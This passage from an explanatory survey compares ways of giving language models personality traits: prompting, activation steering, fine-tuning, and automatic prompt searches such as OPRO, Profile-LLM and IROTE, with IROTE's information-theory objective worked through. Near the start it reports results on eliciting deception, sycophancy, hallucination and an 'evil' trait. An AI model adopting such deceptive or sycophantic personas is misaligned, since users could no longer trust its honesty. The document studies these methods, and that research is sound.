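| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Prompting worked much better than steering for characters that require knowledge. A prompt with Marie Curie's name lets the model draw on facts about her life, while steering along a single direction mostly changes the tone. Prompts did worst on misaligned behaviours, consistent with the resistance that Lee and colleagues found for psychopathy. Steering was hardly better on these behaviours on average, although it scored over 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination (making things up).

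Steering had a small advantage on personality traits, but its replies were much less relevant and coherent. Across all behaviours, they scored 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with roughly 80 and 88 for prompting. Many of them expressed the behaviour but strayed from the question.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found a likely reason. Ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token, while a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. They therefore trained a steering method to imitate a prompt by setting the strength separately for each token. The table gives average scores for three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), after they adjusted the steering to make its replies as coherent as the prompted ones.

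| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Token-by-token steering, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Token-by-token steering, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength closed much of the gap with prompting, and varying it in every layer of the network closed the rest. The method could slightly outdo the prompts because it learned only from cases where prompting had worked. Steering was less successful with formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 86% of these when they were in the prompt and 72% with the best steering method. A prompt can specify details, such as the number of sections, that a single steering direction can't.

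Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Llama 3 on 100,000 short dialogues. To make the dialogues realistic, they used text generators trained on Facebook posts by people with known Big Five scores. They compared two training methods. One teaches the model to imitate the dialogues, and the other, DPO, also teaches it to avoid the opposite trait level.

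With a plain instruction, the larger model (70 billion parameters) averaged 5.0 on the BFI, the maximum, when told to show a high level of a trait, and 1.6 when told to show a low level. Fine-tuned versions also averaged 5.0 for high levels, and 1.3 or 1.4 for low ones. Their prompts also stated the trait and its level, so this small improvement is what training adds to a prompt. The plain instruction raised even neuroticism to 5.0, so the trouble older models had with this trait is not a fixed limit of prompting, at least on a questionnaire.

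The advantage of training was clearer in written text. A classifier trained on the Facebook posts recognised the intended trait level in 80% of posts from the trained generators, but in only 59% of those GPT-4o-mini wrote from a prompt. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison favours the generators because they learned from the same collection of posts as the classifier. But it suggests that a model prompted to have a trait can show it clearly on a questionnaire and still not write much like people who have it.

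Some personality prompts also lowered maths scores. The 70B model averaged 59.8 on two maths tests without a persona, but 29.1 when prompted for high neuroticism and 32.1 when prompted for low conscientiousness. Models trained by imitation to show the same traits scored 59.4 and 62.5, but the neurotic model trained with DPO scored only 22.1. These scores don't show whether the model reasoned worse or acted out a character who panics and gives up.

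## Searching automatically for a better persona prompt

Some ways of rephrasing a P² portrait could lower GPT-3.5's openness score by almost a point, and it is hard to predict which wording will work best. Automatic prompt search tests wordings repeatedly. A model generates several prompts, a program scores them by how the target model responds, and the best ones are used to generate new prompts. The search needs only the target model's outputs, so it also works with commercial models.

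The two best-known methods, both from 2023, were developed to find better instructions for tasks such as solving maths problems and classifying film reviews. Other researchers later used them for personas.

### Breeding prompts

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, borrowed from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of solutions, vary them and retain the best. One version uses differential evolution, a method designed for lists of numbers. It makes a new candidate $y$ from three existing ones:

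$$y = a + F(b - c)$$

Here $a$ is the best solution so far, $b$ and $c$ are two others, and $F$ sets the size of the change. The algorithm then mixes $y$ with a fourth solution, $x$, and keeps the mixture if it scores higher than $x$.

EvoPrompt has a language model imitate each step, because one sentence can't be subtracted from another. Suppose the aim is an extraverted persona, and the best prompt so far is "You are a cheerful host who knows every neighbour."

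1. **Difference.** The model compares two other prompts, "You love parties and talk to everyone" and "You love parties and lead every group". They differ only in their endings. The shared part stays as it is, since something that several surviving prompts have in common is probably useful.
2. **Mutation.** The model rewrites the differing parts, for instance turning "talk to everyone" into "start conversations with strangers". It then works this into the best prompt, which gives "You are a cheerful host who starts conversations with strangers."
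3. **Crossover.** The model combines the result with the prompt whose place is at stake, "You are a sociable person who laughs easily". The child might be "You are a sociable host who laughs easily and starts conversations with strangers."
4. **Selection.** The program scores the child and the prompt it might replace, and keeps the better one.

Every prompt in the population goes through step 3 before the next round begins. On a test of telling subjective from objective sentences, accuracy was 75.6% when the model could mutate only the differing parts, compared with 69.9% when it could change anything.

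Scoring the prompts takes most of the model calls. If a search writes 10 new prompts in each of 10 rounds and tests each one on 200 questions, every prompt takes one call to write and 200 to score, for a total of 10 × 10 × 201 = 20,100 calls.

### Showing a model the scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which, unlike EvoPrompt, gives the model that writes new prompts the scores of earlier ones. This model, the optimiser, receives a meta-prompt containing the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, three sample tasks and a request for a new prompt that scores as high as possible. At each step, the optimiser writes eight new prompts, and the program scores them and updates the list.

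The list runs from the worst score to the best, which worked better than the reverse or a random order, possibly because what models read last influences them most. Leaving out the scores made the search less effective. Repeating the process also helped. When the optimiser wrote 50 maths instructions at once, none beat the one it had started with, whereas the loop found a much better one within five steps.

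The best instruction for PaLM 2-L, a Google model, was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, the model solved 80.2% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step" and 49.4% for the similar "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." Such differences are the main argument for searching for prompts automatically instead of relying on intuition.

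Yang and colleagues also compared OPRO with EvoPrompt on the maths problems. When both started from generic instructions, OPRO steadily improved while EvoPrompt got worse, which they attribute to EvoPrompt's lack of sample tasks. EvoPrompt did better when its starting instructions mentioned the task. OPRO needs an optimiser that can learn from the list, and *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) examines the limitations of small models in that role.

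### Profile-LLM

Dai, Shie and colleagues (2025), in *Profile-LLM*, applied OPRO to the Big Five. Their method, which they also call PersonaPulse, searches for a profile $Q$ that makes the target model $M$ express a trait as often as possible:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[s(x, M(Q \oplus x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is a test question, $Q \oplus x$ is the profile followed by the question, and $s$ scores the answer. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions, and $\arg\max_Q$ gives the profile with the highest average score.

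The questions come from TRAIT, where two of the four recommendations on offer suit a high scorer. An answer scores 1 if it is one of these high options and 0 otherwise. Since a personality should not depend on how someone phrases a question, Dai and colleagues had a model paraphrase each one and gave credit only if the target model chose a high option both times:

$$S^{ps} = \frac{|S^{\text{original}} \cap S^{\text{paraphrase}}|}{|D|}$$

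The numerator counts the questions that pass in both versions, and $|D|$ is the number of questions. If a model picks a high option for 160 of 200 questions, and also does so for the paraphrases of 140 of those, its score is 140/200 = 0.70.

Each profile has a fixed layout with a career, a personality, values, hobbies and typical behaviour. One extraverted profile belongs to a "Joyful Ambassador" who organises spontaneous art nights. The search goes as follows:

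1. The optimiser reads the three best profiles so far with their scores, along with sample situations. These are open-ended, so that it can't exploit the multiple-choice format. It also has to avoid naming the trait.
2. It writes eight new profiles.
3. The target model answers questions with each profile in its prompt, and the program calculates the scores.
4. The loop runs for 25 steps, or 200 profiles. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, which stopped improving early, it runs for 15.

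Llama 3.1 8B was both the optimiser and the target. For each trait, the researchers used 200 TRAIT questions for the search and another 800 for the final test. The table gives the paraphrase-sensitive scores. The plain description names the trait and lists phrases about it from the Big Five Inventory.

| Trait | No persona | Plain description | P² portrait | Profile-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.386 | 0.706 | 0.819 | 0.846 |
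| Conscientiousness | 0.615 | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| Extraversion | 0.289 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.719 |
| Agreeableness | 0.512 | 0.783 | 0.751 | 0.786 |
| Neuroticism | 0.163 | 0.434 | 0.248 | 0.870 |

Automatic search beats the best simple prompt by a wide margin only on neuroticism. On conscientiousness and agreeableness, the advantage is about two questions in 800. A search therefore helps mainly when ordinary prompts do little to shift a trait.

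Dai and colleagues also gave the model the MPI, a self-rating questionnaire that the search had not used. The optimised profiles were ahead on openness and neuroticism and slightly behind a simpler prompt on the other three traits. For neuroticism, the P² portrait had done very badly on TRAIT but scored 4.32 out of 5 on the MPI, close to the optimised profile's 4.55. The portrait made the model describe itself as anxious but rarely made it give anxious advice, whereas the optimised profile did both.

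It is less clear what kind of character achieved this. The paper includes GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries of profiles from different stages of the search. The "neurotic" profile from step 16 features a crisis negotiator who resolves a hostage situation through "empathy, composure, and strategic communication", which is nearly the opposite of neuroticism. Dai and colleagues interpret the growing danger in these summaries as increasing anxiety. A character used to emergencies may instead treat everyday situations as risky, which would also favour the worried options on TRAIT. The summarised profiles were picked at random from each step, so the winning profile may be more anxious than the ones summarised, as its MPI score suggests. The study also scored each profile only on its target trait, so the neurotic profile may have changed the other four.

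### Other models

The profiles found with Llama 3.1 8B worked on several other models. The table gives the neuroticism scores. "New search" means the researchers reran the search on the model being tested.

| Model | No persona | Plain description | Profile from Llama 3.1 8B | New search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.244 | 0.334 | 0.329 | 0.274 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.415 | 0.324 | 0.311 | 0.222 |
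| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.241 | 0.345 | 0.546 | 0.321 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.291 | 0.563 | 0.785 | 0.861 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.484 | 0.233 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.258 | 0.646 | 0.924 | 0.791 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.324 | 0.918 | 0.986 | 0.941 |

For neuroticism, a search on the model itself did worse than a borrowed profile on every model except Gemma 3 4B, though it should have done at least as well. The search had therefore missed better prompts. A single run can evidently get stuck, so a developer should repeat the search from different starting points.

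The benefit also shrinks as models grow. On Gemma 3 27B, the plain description beat the borrowed profile on conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. The prompt "You are an assistant with neuroticism" alone scored 0.939 on neuroticism. The best models today are far more capable, so searching for a better prompt may help them little with Big Five traits, at least on a test like TRAIT.

The smallest models hardly responded to any prompt. Half of the options on TRAIT indicate a high level of the trait, so guessing twice gives a score of 0.25, and many of Llama 3.2 1B's scores were close to that. With Gemma 3 1B, every kind of prompt lowered every trait, even an instruction to choose the option that shows the trait. Dai and colleagues conclude from this that the model doesn't understand personality, but a model that understood the trait and couldn't follow instructions would fail in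 the same way.

### Stopping early

The search saves its profiles as it runs, so a developer who wants a mildly extraverted assistant could use one from the middle of the search. This is promising for openness, extraversion and neuroticism, whose scores rose fairly evenly over the 25 steps. Scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness rose quickly and then levelled off, which leaves few intermediate profiles.

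However, the even rise appears in smoothed averages of the eight profiles at each step, and any one profile may be well above or below the average. A score of 0.5 could come from a mildly extraverted character or from one who is very outgoing in half of the situations and withdrawn in the rest. The search also changes the whole character. The extraverted profile was an event coordinator planning a wedding at step 6 and the host of a backyard party at step 24. Stopping early can therefore lower a trait's average score, but it doesn't give a weaker version of the same person.

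### Learning from a real person's behaviour

A search can also aim to match a particular person. In *DPRF* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays three roles. As the role-player, it writes what the person might say, for example in a debate. As the analyst, it compares this with what the person really said and lists the differences in beliefs, goals, emotions and so on. As the editor, it revises the persona to remove those differences. The cycle repeats up to 15 or 20 times. The editor works from a description of what is wrong, whereas OPRO's optimiser has to infer this from scores.

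The similarity in meaning between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's texts and the real ones rose from 0.18 to 0.69 for posts about depression and from 0.31 to 0.66 for film reviews, but much less for debates (0.58 to 0.61) and interviews (0.43 to 0.49). The four smaller models hardly improved on interviews. Yao and colleagues attribute the small gains on interviews to the things besides personality that shape them, such as the interviewer's style.

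The scores may also have improved because details of the real text leaked into the persona. The analyst reads the person's real text and recommends additions to the persona, and the program then scores the new attempt against the same text. For film reviews, the role-player is initially told only whether the review is positive or negative. The revised persona can include which film the person saw and what they thought of it. In debates and interviews, the topic is clear from the start, so there is less to leak, and these tasks improved least. Yao and colleagues don't report a test on other texts by the same people, so the study doesn't show how much the revised persona captures about the person.

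Other methods test the persona on new behaviour. *DEEPER Insight into Your User* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduced errors in predicting the behaviour of 4,800 users by 32.2% by revising their personas over four rounds. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents Narriva, which turns a person's past answers about privacy into a short persona, revises the persona until it reproduces those answers, and then uses it to predict answers to separate questions. The predictions were up to 87% accurate, and they were better than those of a model without a persona by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The personas also used 80% to 95% fewer tokens than the raw answers.

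IRIS, from *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (Wu, 2026), keeps revising a user's persona as they use a system. When a prediction fails, a model changes only the parts of the persona responsible for the error, and a check blocks changes that are too large. Wu tested it on 100 users of a Reddit forum where people judge who is wrong in a dispute. IRIS predicted their verdicts 61% of the time, compared with 58% without a persona and 50% for guessing. With only 100 people, a three-point lead could easily be due to chance.

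### The search learns what the score rewards

All these methods keep prompts that score well, including those that were merely lucky. Suppose 200 prompts would each pass 70% of all possible questions. If we test each one on its own random set of 200 questions, the luckiest will pass about 78%. Yang and colleagues found that scores during the search were often 5% to 20% higher than on new questions, which is why Dai and colleagues' 800 separate questions matter.

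New questions don't help if the score rewards the wrong thing. EvoPrompt's best instruction for sorting questions into six types, such as people or places, specified answers "understandable for non-native English speakers". This has nothing to do with the task, but the instruction raised accuracy from 50.6% to 68.0%. An irrelevant detail like this does no harm when only accuracy matters, but in a persona prompt it becomes part of the character.

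The evolutionary search in *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) rewarded personas for being unlike one another, to get more varied ideas from a model. The final set was far more spread out than a random selection, but only 0.2% of the original personas had a close match in the final set, compared with 59% for the random selection. The search had selected outliers, which are useful for brainstorming but not for a survey.

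For traits, a search rewarded for questionnaire answers may find superficial elicitation, because the score doesn't penalise it. Profile-LLM is only partly protected, because TRAIT tests the advice a model gives rather than its actions. The remedy is to reward behaviour. *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (Wang, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulation of 80 people in a school during a shooting. Without adjustment, the characters nearly always ran or hid, whereas experts expected 12% to freeze and 10% to fight back. After each run, a model rewrote the personas of characters whose behaviour was too common, for instance by making a security guard a former combat medic. Averaged over four models, the divergence from the experts' estimates fell from 4.61 to 0.20, where 0 is a perfect match.

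This shows that changing a persona can change what a model does, not just how it describes itself. But the model that rewrote each persona had access to the behaviour the character was supposed to show, so some personas may have nearly stated the action. The accuracy of the target also depended on the experts' estimates.

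## How a self-reflection is written and optimised

A profile from Profile-LLM describes a whole character, including a career and hobbies that may have little to do with the trait. IROTE (In-context Self-Reflective Optimization for Trait Elicitation) instead searches for a few first-person sentences about the trait alone. Bai and colleagues released the method in August 2025 and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. They wanted one short text that would overcome superficial elicitation by bringing out a trait in any task, from questionnaires to stories.

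The finished text is a numbered list in which each line states a conviction or tendency and then gives a typical action. GPT-4o's reflection for neuroticism has three lines and about 40 words. It begins, "I overthink disasters, e.g.: I imagine scenarios like losing my job unexpectedly". The other two lines describe lying awake because of big events and being upset for hours by a simple joke. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the list follows the words "Given the following insights about me".

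### The psychology behind the method

The idea of self-reflection comes from psychologist Michael Berzonsky's 1990 theory of identity. Bai and colleagues take from it the claim that people form their traits by actively reflecting on experiences that matter to their identity.

The theory itself is more limited. As Berzonsky, Soenens and colleagues (2013), in *Development and Validation of the Revised Identity Style Inventory (ISI-5)*, explain, a sense of identity gives people a frame of reference for making decisions and interpreting their experience. People differ in how they build and revise it, and the theory distinguishes three styles:

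- Informational: they look for information about themselves, question their self-image and change it when the evidence contradicts it.
- Normative: they adopt the goals and standards of their family or other important groups fairly automatically, and then defend them.
- Diffuse-avoidant: they put off questions about who they are, and let the situation decide how they act.

Only people with the informational style are especially self-reflective. One questionnaire item for the normative style is "I automatically adopt and follow the values I was brought up with", which sounds a lot like Schwartz's value of tradition. So many traditional people may have reached their values with little self-reflection, but IROTE uses a self-reflection for tradition, as it does for every other trait. The theory also concerns how people deal with questions of identity, not how they become extraverted or anxious.

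IROTE also reverses the order in which a reflective person works from experience towards a self-image. It starts from the trait, and a model with no past of its own invents habits to fit it. The instructions for improving the text describe it as a "control policy" for an agent that has to complete tasks, and don't mention identity. The format, a first-person conviction with an example, therefore comes from the psychology, but the psychology isn't evidence that this format works better than another.

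### Two ways to measure shared information

IROTE's objective combines two quantities from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A variable's entropy, $H$, is the uncertainty about its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For a trait $v$ and a response $y$, it is:

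$$I(v;y) = H(v) - H(v \mid y)$$

Suppose half of all writers are anxious and half are calm, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind a given writer is. Anxious writers send a silent friend a worried message 80% of the time, and calm writers do so 10% of the time. Finding out whether a writer sent a worried message removes about 0.40 bits of the uncertainty on average, and this reduction is the mutual information. It would be 0 if both groups sent worried messages equally often, and 1 bit if every anxious writer sent one and no calm writer did.

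Total correlation extends this idea to more than two variables. Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, define it as the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of everything together:

$$TC(n_1,\dots,n_d) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} H(n_i) - H(n_1,\dots,n_d)$$

If three people watch the same coin toss and each writes down the result, each note contains 1 bit, but the three notes together contain only 1 bit because they are identical. The total correlation is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. It would be 0 if each person had watched a different coin.

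A summary can explain some or all of this overlap. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) measures how much it explains by how far the total correlation drops once the summary $z$ is known. Gao and colleagues give an equivalent formula:

$$TC(n;z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} I(n_i;z) - I(n;z)$$

Here $n$ stands for all the notes together. If the summary is the result of the toss, it shares 1 bit with each note and 1 bit with the whole set, so it explains 3 − 1 = 2 bits, which is all of the overlap. Suppose the first person also noted the result of a second toss that nobody else saw. A summary containing only that result would share 1 bit with one note and 1 bit with the whole set, so it would explain 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because information counts only if more than one note contains it.

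### The objective

In IROTE, the notes are candidate reflections on the same trait, and the summary is the reflection that the method is looking for. The best reflection $e^*$ maximises this sum:

$$e^* = \arg\max_e \; \underbrace{TC(e,\mathcal{E})}_{\text{compactness}} + \beta\, \underbrace{I_e(v;y \mid x)}_{\text{evocativeness}}$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of $K$ candidates $e_1,\dots,e_K$, and $x$ is a task prompt. The subscript in $I_e$ means that the model responds with the reflection $e$ in its prompt. $\beta$ weights the second term.

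Compactness is the total correlation that the reflection explains:

$$TC(e,\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} I(e,e_k) - I(e,\mathcal{E})$$

If most of the candidate reflections for security mention preparing for emergencies and only one mentions checking the smoke alarm every Sunday, a reflection gets credit for including the preparation but not the Sunday check. This assumes that the content the candidates share is what evokes the trait. EvoPrompt makes a similar assumption when it keeps the shared parts of its prompts unchanged. But one model writes all the initial reflections from the same instructions, so they may also share a cliché about the trait.

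Evocativeness is the mutual information between the trait and the response. It is meant to be high when the reflection makes the trait clear in the response.

Bai and colleagues compare this balance to the information bottleneck, an idea from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. Tishby and colleagues wanted to compress a signal without losing the part that matters for some purpose. For instance, a transcript contains far less information than a sound recording but still has all the words. They call the original $X$, the compressed version $\tilde{X}$ and the thing that matters $Y$, and they minimise:

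$$\mathcal{L} = I(\tilde{X};X) - \beta\, I(\tilde{X};Y)$$

The first term is the information that the compressed version keeps about the original, which should be small, and the second is the information it keeps about $Y$, which should be large. With $\beta = 0$, the best solution keeps no information, and as $\beta$ grows, it keeps more.

IROTE's objective has a similar structure. It subtracts $I(e,\mathcal{E})$, the information that the reflection keeps about the whole set of candidates, and adds $\beta$ times the information about the trait. It differs by also adding $\sum_k I(e,e_k)$, which rewards the reflection for keeping information about each candidate separately.

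That extra sum weakens the pressure to be brief. In the coin example, a summary that listed both tosses would share 2 bits with the first note, 1 bit with each of the others and 2 bits with the whole set. It would explain 4 − 2 = 2 bits, exactly as much as a summary of the shared toss alone, so including an unshared detail doesn't change the score. Gao and colleagues point out that copying the whole input is a perfect solution by this measure, and they add a second term to prevent it. IROTE's objective has no such term, so a reflection that pasted all ten candidates together would also get the maximum score for compactness. In practice, the instruction to summarise and the word limit probably keep the reflections short.

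Bai and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ in IROTE's formula to 1, but any other positive number would have led to the same reflections. In the information bottleneck, changing $\beta$ changes the balance between brevity and relevance. IROTE, however, optimises its two terms in turn, with a separate score for each, and neither score includes $\beta$.

### From compactness to a score

Mutual information is an average over everything that a variable could be, whereas the candidates are ten particular texts. Bai and colleagues therefore use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which applies to a single pair of texts:

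$$\text{PMI}(e,e_k) = \log \frac{p(e_k \mid e)}{p(e_k)}$$

If a candidate is 100 times more likely after the reflection than without it, their PMI is log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. When PMI replaces mutual information in the formula for compactness, the terms can be sorted like this:

$$\sum_{k} \text{PMI}(e,e_k) - \text{PMI}(e,\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{k} \log p(e_k \mid e) - \log p(\mathcal{E} \mid e) + \sum_{k} \log \frac{p(e_k \mid e_{1:k-1})}{p(e_k)}$$

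The last sum compares how likely each candidate is given the ones before it ($e_{1:k-1}$) with how likely it is alone. Bai and colleagues assume that the candidates make one another more likely, because they are similar texts about one trait. The last sum is then positive, so leaving it out gives a lower bound on the full expression.

This assumption is plausible, since a model given nine reflections on security should assign a higher probability to a tenth. It also matters less than it seems to, because the last sum doesn't contain $e$ and so can't affect which reflection scores best.

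The remaining part measures whether the reflection has captured what the candidates share. Here is an example with two candidates and invented log-probabilities:

| | Vague reflection | Good summary |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate, given the reflection | −40 | −28 |
| Second candidate, given the reflection | −40 | −28 |
| Second candidate, given the reflection and the first candidate | −25 | −26 |
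| Both candidates together | −65 | −54 |
| Score | −80 + 65 = −15 | −56 + 54 = −2 |

With the vague reflection, reading the first candidate makes the second much easier to predict, so the two share something that the reflection lacks. With the good summary, reading the first candidate hardly helps, because the summary already contains most of what the two share, and the score is close to 0.

Bai and colleagues also want the reflection to account for behaviour, so they add actions that would fit each candidate. They use expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for problems with a hidden variable, which in this case is the behaviour $s$. It alternates between two steps. The first samples the hidden variable using the current solution, and the second looks for a new solution that fits the samples. The technique relies on another lower bound, which holds for any distribution $q(s)$ over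 behaviours:

$$\log p(e_k \mid e) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\log p(e_k, s \mid e)\big] + H(q)$$

The two sides are equal when $q(s)$ is the probability of the behaviour given both the candidate and the reflection, so that is where the samples should come from. The working score for compactness is then:

$$R_1(e) = \sum_{k,j} w_{kj}\,\big[\log p(e_k \mid e) + \log p(s_{kj} \mid e)\big] - \log p(\mathcal{E} \mid e)$$

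Here $s_{kj}$ is behaviour $j$ for candidate $k$. Its weight $w_{kj}$ is the probability of that behaviour when the model's prompt contains the candidate and the previous round's reflection. A reflection scores well if it makes both the candidates and their behaviours likely, after the same deduction for the whole set.

To separate the two logarithms in the brackets, Bai and colleagues assume that a candidate and its behaviour are independent once the reflection is known. This is true only if the reflection contains everything the two have in common. The search is supposed to find such a reflection, so the assumption is least accurate in the early rounds.

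### From mutual information to a score for evocativeness

To measure evocativeness, IROTE needs a trait evaluator. It is written $q_\omega(v \mid y,x)$ and estimates the probability that the response $y$ to the task $x$ shows the trait $v$. Gao and colleagues describe a lower bound on mutual information that works with any such estimate. Applied to traits, it is:

$$I_e(v;y \mid x) \ge H(v \mid x) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\omega(v \mid y,x)\big]$$

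The better the evaluator, the closer the two sides are. Entropy is never negative here, so Bai and colleagues drop it and still have a lower bound. They then replace the average over possible traits with the one target trait, and estimate the rest from $N$ tasks with $M_2$ responses each:

$$R_2(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M_2} p_e(y_i^j \mid x_i)\, \log q_\omega(v \mid y_i^j, x_i)$$

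Each response contributes the logarithm of its evaluator score, weighted by $p_e$, the response's probability when the reflection is in the prompt. The table compares three reflections on an example task with two possible answers, which have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For simplicity, these probabilities are the same for all three reflections, and only the evaluator's scores differ.

| Reflection | Score of the likelier answer | Score of the other answer | Weighted average | $R_2$ |
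|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.54 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.75 | −0.38 |

For A, the calculation is 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.3 = −0.06 − 0.48 = −0.54. B scores higher because it expresses the trait steadily, whereas A has one strong answer and one weak one. C has a higher average than B but a lower $R_2$, because the logarithm penalises a weak answer more than it rewards a very strong one. This suits a method meant to make a trait appear consistently.

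The weights in this example add up to 1, but the printed formula doesn't ensure that they do. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a response can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. If a new reflection made both of B's answers ten times less likely, $R_2$ would rise from −0.34 to −0.034, even though the answers were no better. To avoid this, a program has to rescale the weights or take a plain average over newly sampled answers.

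Taken literally, the mutual information term also conflicts with the goal. Suppose a reflection makes half of the responses show security, and a reader can always tell which half. The mutual information is then 1 bit. If the reflection improves until every response shows security, the trait no longer varies, so the mutual information falls to 0, its lowest possible value.

The working score, $R_2$, doesn't have this problem. It reaches its maximum of 0 when the evaluator is certain that every response shows the trait, which is what a developer wants. But it no longer gives any information about the quantity it was derived from, mutual information. Since $R_2$ is at most 0 and mutual information is at least 0, the inequality between them holds for any reflection, regardless of its quality.

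### One round of the search

Before the search, GPT-4o writes ten initial reflections for the trait. It is instructed to write lines that combine a reflection with an "action comparison", and one example is preferring to travel to a new country over revisiting a familiar one. Many of the finished lines still have this structure, such as "I attend official events rather than informal gatherings" in the reflection for authority. Naming the rejected alternative makes the trait more specific because it shows what such a person would give up.

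A round then has five steps:

1. **Behaviours.** The model reads each of the ten candidates and produces three behaviours that fit it, 30 in total. Someone who maintains harmony in a team might, for instance, calm down an argument.
2. **Summary.** The model combines the candidates into several shorter versions, and the program keeps the one with the highest $R_1$.
3. **Responses.** The target model responds to every task six times with this summary in its prompt.
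4. **Evaluation.** The trait evaluator scores each response.
5. **New candidates.** The model reads reflections along with their scores, analyses them step by step, and writes improved ones. The program calculates $R_2$ for ten new candidates and picks the best.

The ten candidates go into the next round, and the winner of the fifth round is the finished reflection. That winner is chosen for its evocativeness, and $R_1$ plays no part in the choice.

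The reflections are five lines long at first and usually about three by the end. The prompts set a limit of 50 words, but the model sometimes exceeds it. The finished reflection for agreeableness has more than 70 words.

Bai and colleagues use the value of security to illustrate a round. The earlier reflection includes calmly resolving disagreements and owning a well-stocked first-aid kit. The later one includes "Plan backups and contingencies; report hazards" and careful research before new investments. The task is a question about whether combining emotional intuition with logic gives a more comprehensive approach. Responses without the new reflection mention innovative ideas and the limits of cold logic, while those with it mention preparing for risks and taking security measures.

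The second set of responses clearly expresses security, but the question wasn't about safety. Real people who value security don't bring it up in every conversation. The evaluator rewards showing the trait in each task, relevant or not, so the search could favour a caricature over a realistic person.

### What the evaluator rewards

The example uses an open question, but the searches in the experiments used questionnaires. The tasks came from the 21-item and 57-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) for values, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) for moral foundations, and the Big Five Inventory (BFI) for personality. Each item has an expected answer at one end of the scale, and the evaluator, a simple rule, gave a response a higher score the closer it was to that end.

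The search takes little compute because the questionnaire has few items and no second model has to judge the responses. But a search that rewards questionnaire answers doesn't penalise superficial elicitation, although the formula for $R_2$ would allow stories or decisions as tasks. Some of the wording is also close to the test's. For example, the neuroticism reflection includes "I struggle to stay calm", and the BFI asks about remaining calm in tense situations.

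If these reflections work beyond questionnaires, that may be due more to their format than to the search. A line that combines a general conviction with a concrete action gives the model something to apply to a new situation. Bai and colleagues also attribute the method's range to this combination of abstract descriptions and experiences. However, most of the "experiences" in the finished reflections are general habits, and none is as specific as the backstory about the mother who spent her child's allowance on roses.

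The evaluator scores only the target trait, so a reflection can also express other traits. The reflection for tradition ends with "I adapt ancient practices for modern sustainable living", which expresses change and concern for nature as much as respect for custom. The reflection for power includes guiding and mentoring others, so it describes a supportive manager more than someone who wants to dominate people. GPT-4o's pleasant default character probably explains this gentleness. In the benevolence reflection, the narrator secretly pays for a stranger's meal, though Schwartz defined benevolence as care for people one is close to. A score that subtracted points for values on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle might prevent some of this.

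### How the program differs from the theory

The program that Bai and colleagues ran doesn't follow the formulas exactly, partly because a candidate could lead to far too many behaviours to list. They therefore included the behaviours in the reflections, using the format "reflection, e.g.: action". Writing a new line also produces its behaviour, so the program doesn't need the separate sampling of behaviours in step 1.

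This required a new formula for compactness. It treats each candidate as one of several possible paraphrases, and a good summary has to make all of them likely. The formula still subtracts a term for the whole set of candidates, but it compares the summary with rival summaries. Requiring a summary to work for paraphrases is sensible because the result then depends less on the exact wording of any one candidate.

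Temperature, which controls how much chance is involved when a model picks the next token, also affects what $R_2$ measures. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.01 when they calculated evocativeness, so a model's six responses to the same item would nearly always be identical. The score can still reward a reflection for working consistently across different items, but it hardly tests whether the model would give the same answer twice at a normal temperature. They used a temperature of 1.0 for the questionnaires in the final evaluation.

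The prompt for writing new candidates gives 10 as the highest possible score, but $R_2$ can't exceed 0, so the program must either convert $R_2$ to another scale or show the model a different score.

### Ratings instead of probabilities

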